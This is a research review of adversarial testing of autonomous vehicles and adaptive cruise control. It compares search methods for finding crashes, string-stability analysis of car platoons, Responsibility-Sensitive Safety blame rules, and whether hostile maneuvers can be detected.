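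For the cross-entropy search, Chang and colleagues used Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes, and VerifAI, a testing toolkit. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) explains that a Scenic program defines a range of scenarios, and VerifAI picks one, has it simulated and uses the result to choose the next. The attacker followed a behavior template, and the search filled in the details. The reinforcement-learning attacker had no template. It received 346 numbers, including lidar data, and controlled its own acceleration and steering.

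| Average of four runs | Better | Single lane, cross-entropy | Single lane, reinforcement learning | Multi-lane, cross-entropy | Multi-lane, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 samples | Higher | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
| Seconds per simulation | Lower | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Discrepancy | Lower | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion | Lower | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
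| Risk | Higher | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |
| Difference from a non-adversarial driver | Lower | 1.067 | 0.883 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

In a single lane, cross-entropy search found five times as many failures as the other attacker. Chang and colleagues think the template may partly explain this, because it suited such a specific task. The other attacker's reward may also have held it back. Until the end of each drive, it earned points only for moving forward and going fast, so the reward didn't reflect how close a collision was, and the attacker lost points whenever it slowed down.

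On the multi-lane road, where steering matters too, reinforcement learning found 31% more failures per sample than cross-entropy search, but its simulations took more than three times as long. In an hour of simulation, cross-entropy search would find about 193 failures and reinforcement learning about 77. In the single lane, they would find about 528 and 51, respectively. Chang and colleagues don't state whether the 1,000 samples include the reinforcement-learning program's training. If the training was extra, reinforcement learning required more simulation than these figures include.

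The two diversity scores describe how well the failures cover a space of features, such as which cars crashed and how fast they were going. Dispersion measures the largest gap. If failures lie at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a line, the gap between 0.2 and 0.9 has a radius of 0.35. Discrepancy measures how unevenly the failures are spread. If a tenth of the space contains half of the failures, the discrepancy is at least 0.4.

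In the single lane, reinforcement learning did slightly better on both dispersion and discrepancy, even though cross-entropy search had five times as many failures with which to fill the gaps. Many of those failures must have been similar. On the multi-lane road, reinforcement learning had lower dispersion but clearly worse discrepancy, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

The risk score combines features such as how fast the victims were going when they hit each other. By this measure, reinforcement learning found the more dangerous failures on the multi-lane road but the less dangerous ones in the single lane.

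Chang and colleagues also conclude that the reinforcement-learning attacker drove more realistically. They compared features such as hard braking and time spent outside the lane with those of a non-adversarial driver, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The averages favor reinforcement learning, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the single lane, for example, reinforcement learning scored 0.883 ± 0.614 and the other method scored 1.067 ± 0.767. The multi-lane score of 0.009 ± 0.171 is either a rough estimate or a mistake, because a true divergence can't be negative and four values of zero or more that average 0.009 can't vary that much. These results don't establish which method produces more ordinary-looking driving.

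### One failure found many times

A program that has learned one successful attack can repeat it in every later trial, so a high crash count may reflect repetition more than discovery. Warner and colleagues' truck experiment shows how misleading such a count can be. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, while diffusion-based failure sampling caused a crash in only 3.1%, or nine crashes.

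The second method works much like cross-entropy search, keeping the most dangerous 30% of its samples and learning from them, but it uses a diffusion model instead of a simple distribution. Diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators, can represent several separate groups of failures at once. The nine crashes it found were more varied, and the errors that caused them were far more likely. When Warner and colleagues analyzed 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing, they found only three groups. The nine crashes still need checking, because four of them required the truck to brake harder than it physically could.

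Both methods disturbed the truck's perception, not another driver's behavior, so these crashes aren't adversarial maneuvers. But the same problem arises when the search controls a car. Humeniuk and colleagues first removed near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each crash. That left about 200 failures for each of the two driving programs they tested. They then described each failure as a sequence of events and counted how many events they had to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another. For example, "cut in, brake, crash" is one change away from "cut in, crash". Grouping similar sequences left about 12 patterns per program.

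As with Acero's clusters, the number of patterns depends on the researchers' choices. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned their grouping to match about 100 scenarios that they had sorted by hand. Diversity scores also depend on which features go into them, and different scores can give conflicting results. Entropy measures how evenly failures are spread across types. In *SimFusion*, the new tool had the highest entropy in one Autoware scenario, and a rival method had the highest in another. None of these measures examines the victim car's software, so they can't show whether two very different maneuvers exploit the same flaw. Finding that out still requires reading logs, as Song and colleagues did.

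### When a search finds nothing

If a car has a probability p of failing in each random test, its chance of passing N independent tests is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ᴺ

If the truck failed in 0.15% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 tests would be about 5%. The truck's clean record is therefore good evidence that it crashes in fewer than about 0.15% of such runs. It doesn't rule out crashes, and the two guided methods later found some.

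The formula applies only to random tests, not to situations that an attacker sets up on purpose. A guided search that finds nothing doesn't support even a claim like the 0.15% one, because it may have focused on the wrong region or followed a template that excluded the attack. In their survey, Corso and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the scenario space the tests have covered, and stopping when new tests barely add to it. That is a sensible stopping rule, but a small gap in coverage can still contain an attack.

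No number of simulations can rule out an attack. That takes formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement under every condition the proof covers. One approach, reachability analysis, calculates all the situations that could arise and checks that none is unsafe. For example, two cars might be driving at 25 m/s, both able to brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car always brakes fully within half a second of the front car starting to brake, the gap between them can shrink by at most 12.5 m. Any larger starting gap is therefore safe, however the front car brakes.

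A full driving system is much harder to verify than two cars in a line. The proof has to cover every possible sequence of events, and Corso and colleagues note that these techniques generally can't handle large neural networks. Developers can more realistically verify a small part, such as a cruise controller, and search for failures in the rest. Even then, the proof applies only to the mathematical model. If the rear car starts braking a second late, or has worse tires than the car in front, a 12.5 m gap is no longer enough.

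## Can one car make the cars behind it collide?

An attacker at the front of a line of cars can cause hard braking at the back just by slowing slightly, if each car behind responds more strongly than the one ahead of it. D4+ looks for ways to exploit this amplification in cars that use adaptive cruise control. Researchers have measured the same effect in production cars, but those cars keep much longer gaps than the simulated cars that D4+ caused to crash.

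### How ACC responds to the car in front

ACC measures the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use a common equation for the response:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − s₀ − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here s₀ is the gap the car would leave at a standstill, and T is the time gap, the extra spacing measured in seconds of travel. The first part of the equation corrects a gap that is too long or too short, and the second adjusts the car's speed to match the car ahead. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to the gap error and the speed difference, respectively.

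Manufacturers keep their controllers secret, so Gunter and colleagues estimated these numbers from test drives. For a full-size sedan on its shortest setting, they got k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338, T = 0.82 s and s₀ = 8 m. At 20 m/s, the sedan's target gap is 8 + 0.82 × 20, or about 24 m. If the car ahead suddenly slowed by 2 m/s, the sedan would brake at 0.338 × 2, or about 0.7 m/s². A gap that was 5 m too short would add only 0.26 m/s² of braking. The best fit also included a delay of almost a second before the sedan responded.

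### How a small dip grows

Suppose a car drops suddenly from 20 to 18 m/s and the car behind does the same 1.5 s later. The second car gets 3 m closer in that time. If it keeps a time gap of 1 s, its target gap shrinks by only 2 m, so it is 1 m too close and has to go slower than 18 m/s for a while to fall back. The third car then has to respond to a dip of more than 2 m/s. If the second car kept a time gap of 2 s instead, its target gap would shrink by 4 m and it wouldn't need to slow any further.

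The growth compounds from car to car. Suppose a dip in speed grows by a factor of 1.3 at each car. A dip of 2 m/s at the front becomes 2.6 m/s at the first follower, then 3.4, then 4.4, and about 5.7 m/s at the fourth. If each car instead reduced the dip by 20%, the fourth follower would slow by only 0.8 m/s. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they travel backward, and string unstable if they grow.

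A general test for string stability appears in a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*. For the ACC equation above, if the cars respond without delay, it works out as:

k₁ × T² + 2 × k₂ × T ≥ 2

The sedan scores about 0.6 on its shortest setting and 0.7 on its longest, so it fails on both. Delay makes stability harder. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) shows that the lag between a command and the car's response sets a minimum time gap for a string-stable line of cars.

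The followers in D4+ keep a fixed distance at every speed, so T is zero and the left side of the condition is too. No choice of k₁ and k₂ can therefore make the line stable. Korbmacher and colleagues write that researchers had established by the mid-1990s that fixed-distance following "must be ruled out" for this reason.

### Do production cars amplify braking?

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. According to the fitted equations, all seven were string unstable on both their shortest and longest following-distance settings. The team then drove seven identical sedans in a line behind a lead car, all on the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower slowed more than the one before it, until the last dropped below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver took over. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25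 mph, a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted equation had predicted a dip of only 21 mph, so it may understate how much slowdowns grow.

Longer gaps can keep a dip in speed from growing as it passes down a line of cars, but not on every road. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) tested ten production cars at 30 to 60 km/h in 2019. On a nearly flat track, a dip more than doubled along the line with the shortest gaps and shrank by almost half with the longest. On a track with slopes and bends, dips grew at every gap setting, even though the lead car held a steady speed. In one run with short gaps, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h, and the last two cars came very close to each other.

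*Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports more recent road tests, from November 2023, in which one car with an up-to-date Level 2 system never settled at a constant speed, even behind a leader driving steadily. It sped up and slowed down by about 0.9 m/s in a cycle of 27 seconds, and the car behind it failed to damp the swings. This was one of three cars in the campaign, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (September 2026), which presents a method for predicting the movements of a line of vehicles, still treats it as established that some production ACC systems amplify speed changes, but it relies on earlier tests.

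Human drivers may damp disturbances better than ACC does, but this is less certain. El-Baklish, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024), in *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, analyzed recordings from two test tracks and found that human drivers damped disturbances in 87.5% of the paper's estimates, while ACC often amplified them. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) simulated one fleet using a single commercial ACC system and another with human drivers. The fleets' average speeds were similar, but the ACC fleet's speed varied about three times as much. But Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

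Amplification doesn't have to end in a collision, because a car can slow down a lot and still have room. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a 2019 trip in which Knoop and colleagues drove seven Level 2 cars in a line on public roads for almost 500 km. When every car used ACC, the line became unstable, and changes in the lead car's speed created a risk of rear-end collisions. That risk is closer to what an attacker would want, although nobody was attacking these cars.

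### Earlier models of attacks on a line of cars

Groza modeled what happens when such a line has to stop. In the model, each driver begins to brake one reaction time after the driver in front, as the line approaches a fixed obstacle. The number of cars that crash has an upper limit:

number of crashed cars < braking distance ÷ (gap − speed × reaction time)

At 130 km/h, the braking distance is about 95 m. With a gap of two seconds, or 72 m, and a reaction time of 1.5 s, the pile-up is limited to about five cars. If an attacker tampers with the taillights and delays each driver by another 0.4 s, the limit rises to about 26. Once the reaction time reaches two seconds, the pile-up continues for as long as cars keep arriving. The model is pessimistic because it assumes drivers react only to the car directly ahead, whereas real drivers can often see brake lights farther up the road.

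Groza also calculated how an attacker could bunch corrupted cars together by changing their speeds. If a quarter of the cars were corrupted and a new one arrived every two seconds, the attacker could gather almost 50 of them into one line within an hour. Without hacking, an attacker has to find a suitable line already on the road.

The brake-only attacker that Salgado, Cardenas and colleagues studied in 2022 needed no hacking, and their search found successful attacks even so.

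### What D4+ found

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues placed four cars in a row on a straight highway in CARLA. The front car was the attacker and tried to make two of the others collide. They assumed that heavy traffic made lane changes impossible. Each follower drove at a set speed when it had room and kept a fixed distance once it caught up with the car ahead.

The researchers first gave the attacker two fixed speed patterns, one continuous and one intermittent, and let the search choose the details. They tested these with following distances of 2 to 9 m and a target speed of 20 m/s. They then removed the fixed patterns and let the search choose pedal positions at regular intervals, with a smooth curve joining them. They tested this version with distances of 3 to 15 m and speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s, both from a standing start and after the cars had reached a steady speed.

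| Attacker's speed pattern | Estimated runs per method | Crashes found by Bayesian optimization | Crashes found by cross-entropy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, continuous | 800 | 246 (31%) | 185 (23%) |
| Fixed, intermittent | 800 | 178 (22%) | 169 (21%) |
| Free, from a standing start | 3,900 | 1,594 (41%) | 369 (9%) |
| Free, from a steady speed | 3,900 | 1,840 (47%) | 869 (22%) |

The free patterns produced about six times as many crashes as the fixed ones, mostly because they were given more runs. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues made 100 runs for each combination of settings. The table's percentages assume that they tested every whole-meter distance, which would give each search 800 runs with a fixed pattern and 3,900 with a free one. By this estimate, Bayesian optimization succeeded in 22–31% of runs with fixed patterns and 41–47% with free ones. Cross-entropy search did no better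 with free patterns, and its success rate from a standing start fell to 9%. The ranges of speed and distance also differed, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the pattern.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues think cross-entropy search needed more than 100 runs to handle so many choices. Bayesian optimization quickly converged on attacks that worked, so many of its 1,840 crashes are probably variations on a few maneuvers. When the researchers grouped the successful attacks for the conditions they examined most closely, they found two or three clusters.

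Most of the measured crashes were fairly mild. With the fixed patterns, the colliding cars differed in speed by an average of 6 to 9 km/h, depending on the pattern and the search method. The worst crash had a difference of 25 km/h, which could cause serious injuries.

### Why very short and very long gaps both protect the followers

The attacker needs the first follower to stop in time and a later one to crash. If the gaps are very small, the first follower has no time to respond and hits the attacker car. With the continuous pattern and Bayesian optimization, the first follower hit the attacker car in all 100 runs at each gap of 2, 3 and 4 m. At 5 m, it did so in nine runs, and the other 91 attacks succeeded.

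One extra meter thus turned complete failure into almost complete success. This sharp change suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how the researchers tuned the followers' controllers, and perhaps on the distance they counted as a crash. A car with different brakes or a different delay might have a different danger zone or none.

With larger gaps, the later followers also have time to recover. Most fixed-pattern attacks succeeded at 5 to 7 m, and most free-pattern attacks at 7 to 9 m. Attacks at greater distances worked better when the cars were going faster, as one would expect if the time between cars matters more than the distance. A car covers 9 m in 0.45 s at 20 m/s and in 0.3 s at 30 m/s.

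Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues also write that the controller avoided every collision at 14 m or more in the tests with fixed patterns. But the range they give for those tests ends at 9 m, so it is unclear which runs support this claim.

### Production cars leave far more room

| Cars in the line | Gap at 20 m/s | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| D4+, where most fixed-pattern attacks succeeded | 5–7 m | 0.25–0.35 |
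| D4+, largest gap tested | 15 m | 0.75 |
| ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC | 16–44 m | 0.8–2.2 |
| Seven 2018 models, shortest setting | 21–28 m | 1.1–1.4 |
| Seven 2018 models, longest setting | 40–54 m | 2.0–2.7 |

The rows for the 2018 models are calculated from the equations that Gunter and colleagues fitted, at a speed of 20 m/s. The standard's range comes from Korbmacher and colleagues. Even the largest gap in the D4+ tests was shorter than the standard's minimum, and at 25 or 30 m/s it was even shorter in seconds. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) notes that commercial ACC tends to leave longer time gaps than human drivers, so there is no sign that manufacturers are moving toward the D4+ settings.

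Gaps this small are more typical of experiments in which cars also communicate by radio. According to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026), the shortest time gap at which string stability has been shown in a physical experiment is 0.25 s, and those cars received information from the vehicle ahead. The D4+ followers had similar gaps but no radio communication. The crash counts are therefore a better warning for designers of tightly packed convoys than for drivers using ordinary ACC.

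Longer gaps alone don't make ACC safe. Ciuffo and colleagues estimate that production ACC takes 1 to 1.5 s to respond. At 20 m/s, that delay would use up 20 to 30 m of the gap, about all of it on the shortest setting, if both cars braked equally hard to a stop. In practice, the driver or automatic emergency braking should step in, but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues describe neither in their simulated cars. Gunter and colleagues warn about the same omission in their own simulations, some of which also ended in collisions. An attack that works only when the driver isn't paying attention and emergency braking fails is much less useful to an attacker than the D4+ figures suggest.

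The attacks would also be hard to disguise as normal driving. The smooth curve between pedal positions prevents sudden jumps, but the maneuvers still used full braking. In the track recordings that El-Baklish and colleagues analyzed, most acceleration and braking stayed within 0.5 m/s². Full braking in a car that can brake at 8 m/s² would be 16 times that, even if the driver pressed the pedal gently at first.

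### Is a longer following distance enough?

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest a following distance of at least 11 m, because the attacker rarely succeeded beyond that, particularly at 20 m/s. But 11 m is a gap of only 0.55 s at that speed and 0.37 s at 30 m/s, and production cars already leave more. The researchers also suggest varying the distance with speed, which is more useful and which most ACC systems already do.

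Lengthening the time gap further would help, but the lane would carry fewer cars. At 20 m/s, a 5 m car takes 0.25 s to pass a point, so a lane can carry at most 3,600 ÷ 1.25, or 2,880, cars per hour with gaps of 1 s. With gaps of 2 s, the maximum falls to 1,600. Drivers in other lanes may also cut into a long gap. However, some of the extra capacity from short gaps is lost after a disturbance. In one set of tests by Ciuffo and colleagues, a disturbance reduced flow by 407 cars per hour with short gaps, 106 with medium gaps and 4 with long ones.

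El-Baklish and colleagues propose a compromise: a car keeps a short time gap in steady traffic and lengthens it when the car ahead changes speed. Their method limits the worst amplification that any disturbance can cause, which suits this problem because an attacker can look for the worst disturbance. In their simulations, the method damped disturbances as they passed down the line of cars. But it limits the total size of the disturbance, not how small the gap between cars can get, so it doesn't rule out a crash. A car also has to slow down more to lengthen its gap, and it may do so too late if the attacker brakes hard.

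A stricter condition, called overdamped string stability, does guarantee that cars following one another won't collide, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. For the ACC equation above, again without delay, it becomes very simple:

k₂ × T ≥ 1

Gunter and colleagues' sedan reaches only 0.28 on its shortest setting and 0.34 on its longest. To meet the formula with a time gap of 1.5 s, it would need to react to speed differences about twice as strongly as it does on the shortest setting. Passengers would feel sharper braking, and Korbmacher and colleagues think manufacturers accept instability partly because they prioritize comfort. Real cars also have delays and limited braking force, so meeting the formula wouldn't guarantee safety on the road.

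When Ciuffo and colleagues set only one or two cars in the middle of the line to the longest gap and left the others on the shortest, the dips grew slightly less and considerably less traffic flow was lost. A human driver who leaves plenty of room might interrupt an attack in the same way, but the D4+ tests included no such driver.

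## Can a hostile maneuver be told apart from ordinary driving?

Suppose an AV is following a van on a highway, and a car has stopped in their lane. The van driver steers around the stopped car at the last moment. The AV couldn't see past the van, and it hits the stopped car. An investigator could ask whether the van driver broke a rule, whether they were to blame for the crash, whether their driving was unusual, and whether they intended harm. Research on hostile driving often treats these questions as one, although the answers can differ for a single maneuver.

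| Question | Van driver who swerves late | Distracted driver who runs a red light and hits the AV |
|---|---|---|
| Did the driver break a rule? | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Is the driver to blame for the crash? | Unclear | Yes |
| Was the driving unusual? | Only slightly | Yes |
| Did the driver intend harm? | The movement alone can't show it | No |

Acero's low-liability constraints test whether a maneuver breaks rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is used to assign blame, and anomaly detectors detect unusual driving. No published method appears to establish intent from a car's movements alone.

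### How RSS assigns blame

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS starts from the duty of care, the tort-law principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, which is of little use to a computer, so RSS replaces the principle with distances and accelerations.

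The central formula gives the gap that a car should keep from the car in front:

safe distance = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed, v₂ is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case. The front car brakes at B, the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time, then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

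Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 s for the rear car's response time, 2 m/s² for its maximum acceleration during that time, 4 m/s² for its minimum braking afterward, and 8 m/s² for the front car's maximum braking. With both cars at 20 m/s, these values give a safe distance of about 34 m. Production adaptive cruise control takes at least a second to respond, and a 1 s response time raises the distance to 56.5 m. None of the seven 2018 models that Gunter and colleagues tested kept that much room, even on the longest setting. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², about 26 m would be enough with the same 1 s response time. Whether a car was following too closely can therefore depend on the values chosen, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set.

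When the gap becomes unsafe, RSS requires each driver to make a "proper response." The rear car must, after its response time, brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and the front car must not brake harder than B. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines what each driver must do. A car drifting toward one beside it must stop drifting. A driver who cuts in without leaving enough room is therefore to blame for a resulting crash, even if the other car hits them from behind.

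A driver in a crash is responsible if they failed to make the proper response. Both drivers can be responsible, because the proper response includes avoiding a crash caused by someone else's mistake whenever that is possible without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone on the road follows the rules, no collisions occur.

Under these rules, the victims of the D4+ attacks would mostly be at fault. The followers that crashed were usually less than 10 m apart at 20 m/s or more, so under RSS they should already have been braking to open up a gap. The attacker at the front would not be at fault unless it braked harder than B. Hasuo suggests that a manufacturer could use compliance with RSS as evidence that its car acted responsibly, but an attacker whose driving log shows compliance could make the same argument.

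### The driver who wasn't in the crash

The late swerve around a stopped car comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who use it to show a gap in their own rule, RSS. The AV is not responsible, because it kept a safe distance from the van and RSS allowed it to assume that the van was responding properly to whatever was ahead. The van driver failed to respond properly to the stopped car, but never touched it or the AV. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether anyone can blame the van driver for the collision between the AV and the stopped car.

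They could close the gap by having the AV assume that a stopped car might be hidden in front of any vehicle it follows, but they reject this as too cautious for normal traffic. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and highway drivers often follow much more closely than that. The strength of this objection depends on the values used, however. With Hasuo's values, the ordinary RSS distance at 30 m/s is already about 70 m, and allowing for a hidden stopped car would raise it to about 126 m.

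This gap matters for security because the attacker wants to cause a crash without being in it. In some of Acero's attacks, the attacker car hid an obstacle from the victim car. RSS could still help an investigator who applied it to every pair of vehicles, including those that didn't collide, because a crash means somebody broke a rule. If the investigator then held that person responsible, this would catch the attacker, but it would also blame an inattentive driver who narrowly missed an obstacle for every crash behind them.

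Blame can be uncertain even when both cars were in the crash. Xiao and colleagues used three models of a careful driver, and in 24% of the crashes, whether the AV was to blame depended on the model. They also ran their program, without retraining it, on recorded traffic from other kinds of road. Under their main model, the AV was to blame for 76.4% of the crashes on Chinese highways but only 57.5% of those at German roundabouts, where braking alone is less often enough to avoid a crash.

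### Searching for crashes that are the victim's fault

Researchers have designed search programs that earn points only when the AV drives badly. Corso and colleagues did this in 2019 with adaptive stress testing. Their simulated car approached a crosswalk while the program controlled a pedestrian's movements and added errors to the car's sensor readings. In the original version of the method, most of the crashes weren't the car's fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed.

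Corso and colleagues then used RSS to label every moment of a drive as proper or improper, and counted a crash only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time. In most of the crashes the new version found, the car behaved improperly for over a quarter of the drive. In one, it failed to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. The printed formula for runs without a qualifying crash deducts more points the worse the car behaves. This is the opposite of the stated aim and probably a misprint.

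Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to a hostile driver. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied trajectory prediction.) They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker car placed near an AV on a simulated three-lane highway. The AV had also learned to drive by reinforcement learning, with an added safety check on its decisions.

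| Outcome | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
| The AV is at fault and makes no attempt to avoid the crash | 1 |
| The AV is at fault but tries to avoid the crash | 0.5 |
| The other car is at fault but tries to avoid the crash | −0.5 |
| The other car is at fault and makes no attempt to avoid the crash | −1 |

The attacker also lost 0.05 points per time step, which encouraged it to work quickly. The rewards were slightly smaller when both cars shared the blame. In a crash within a lane, the rear car was at fault. A car that hit another while moving into its lane was also at fault. If two cars moved into the middle lane from opposite sides, the one coming from the left bore most of the blame, in line with Chinese traffic law.

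Zhang and colleagues ran a million simulations for each traffic level, with and without the attacker. They list seven categories of crash as the AV's fault but define one of them as the other car's fault, so the counts below exclude it.

| Cars on the road | AV-at-fault crashes without an attacker | AV-at-fault crashes with an attacker | Of these, crashes with a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 96 |
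| 15 | 69 | 755 | 45 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 55 |

The attacker made these crashes 11 to 23 times as common, though they still happened in about one run in 1,000. In over 90% of them, the AV hit the attacker. Across all three traffic levels, the AV caused 196 crashes with third parties with the attacker present and 165 without it. An attacker that wanted to stay out of the crash, as Acero requires, would have gained little. These attacks would be more useful to someone who wanted to be hit, for example to make an insurance claim.

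The verdicts also favor the attacker. Zhang and colleagues judged fault from a single moment just before the crash and left out the part of RSS that accounts for when the danger began. If the attacker had just finished a reckless cut-in, the AV would be blamed as the rear car, even though the attacker would be at fault under the full RSS rule.

### When the other cars drive properly

Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *DynNPC*, tried to prevent the other vehicles from causing crashes. They cite an earlier project that generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all of them another vehicle's fault. They attribute such results to tools that fix the other vehicles' movements before a simulation starts. Because those vehicles can't respond to what is happening, they may run a red light or ram a stationary AV.

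In DynNPC, the other vehicles choose their maneuvers during the drive. They obey traffic lights, and before changing lanes they signal and check for a safe gap (30 m by default). Within these limits, they may yield to the AV, overtake it or drive in a deliberately challenging way. Lu and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo 8.0 in 12-hour runs, each repeated five times, and compared DynNPC with four other tools.

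| Tool | Share of violations caused by Apollo, straight road | Share of violations caused by Apollo, crossroad |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 15% | Not tested |
| AutoFuzz | 17% | 14% |
| CRISCO | 49% | 32% |
| BehAVExplor | 74% | 56% |
| DynNPC | 81% | 82% |

Lu and colleagues assigned these causes using a diagnosis tool based on a large language model, a second tool that traces the causes of collisions, and manual checks. The shares therefore depend partly on an AI system's judgment. The violations included crashes as well as running a red light, crossing a line illegally and failing to reach the destination.

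The vehicles around Apollo in DynNPC follow some stricter rules than Acero's attacker car, which doesn't have to signal. They still exposed about 150 Apollo failures per 12-hour run on the straight road. In one type of failure, an oncoming vehicle turned slowly across Apollo's path at an intersection, and Apollo wrongly marked it as a vehicle to ignore and drove into its side. A driver can therefore trigger a serious failure without breaking any of the test's rules, so an investigator who looked only for broken rules would miss a hostile driver who did this.

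About a fifth of DynNPC's violations were still the other vehicles' fault. Many involved lane changes that satisfied every rule but left Apollo too little time to avoid a crash. Lu and colleagues found that a larger minimum gap reduces this problem but makes the traffic more conservative.

### Measuring how unusual the driving was

An attacker who breaks no rules might still drive differently from everyone else. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Chang and colleagues used to compare an attacker with a normal driver, puts a number on that difference:

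divergence = Σ attacker's share × log(attacker's share ÷ normal share)

The sum covers every kind of behavior being compared. Suppose normal drivers brake hard on 2% of trips and an attacker does so on 20%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.02) + 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.3. An observer gains this much evidence, on average, from each of the attacker's trips. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the attacker, the observer needs log(1,000), or 6.9, which takes about 23 trips. A difference that is obvious in a large set of data may therefore be invisible to someone who sees a single maneuver.

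The result also depends on what the researchers measure. A lane change can have normal speed and steering but hostile timing, which a comparison of braking and steering alone would miss. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022) similarly notes that a program that ignores the surrounding cars is likely to mistake aggressive swerving close to other traffic for a normal lane change. People labeled the benchmark's recordings from an overhead view and marked some stretches as impossible to classify as clearly normal or abnormal.

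Researchers can also compare an attack with harmless driving on the same route, as *Beyond Crash* did for its victim car.

| Average | Normal driving | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Path curvature | 3.47 | 2.89 |
| Hard brakes | 97.46 | 43.62 |
| Steering reversals | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The study treats these results as evidence of stealth because the victim drove at least as smoothly as usual. But by the study's own standard, an attack is stealthiest when it matches normal driving, and the victim braked hard less than half as often as usual. A computer might detect that difference, even though a passenger would be unlikely to complain about it.

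### Have people or detectors been tested?

No published study appears to have shown people low-liability maneuvers and asked whether the driver meant harm. In the closest study, *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, Woo and Ahn (2024) showed 92 people 16 simulated cut-ins and asked whether a human was driving the car that cut in. Viewers answered "human" for 69% of the cut-ins by a real person, compared with 74%, 63% and 35% for three driving programs. The differences between the person and the first two programs weren't statistically significant.

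A programmed attacker car could therefore probably pass for a human driver, as long as it steered smoothly. In a small follow-up, participants drove the other car themselves and found a cut-in less human if it began with a sudden turn of the wheel or if the car cutting in slowed while crossing the lane line. But Woo and Ahn didn't ask whether the driving seemed hostile, and a driver who seems human can still seem dangerous.

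Studies of other attacks show how researchers could run the missing experiment. For *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), 60 people watched simulated drives and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. The researchers told them the study was about weather, revealed the true purpose afterwards, and excluded anyone who had guessed it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), experienced drivers compared malicious road patches with clean ones, and two of the three malicious designs looked as innocent as the clean patches.

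Tests of whether people can spot an attack need harmless examples for comparison, because people also raise false alarms. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), ten students watched videos of simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They marked as suspicious 81% of the videos with a conventional attack, 32% of those with an attack designed to be hard to detect, and 34% of those with no attack. The hard-to-detect attack therefore looked no more suspicious to them than normal operation.

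Nobody appears to have tested an automatic detector on low-liability maneuvers either. Existing detectors have related but different aims:

- *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) describes a system for video from a car's own camera. One part looks for abnormal scenes, another for unusual relative motion between two road users, and a third for individuals who depart from their predicted paths.
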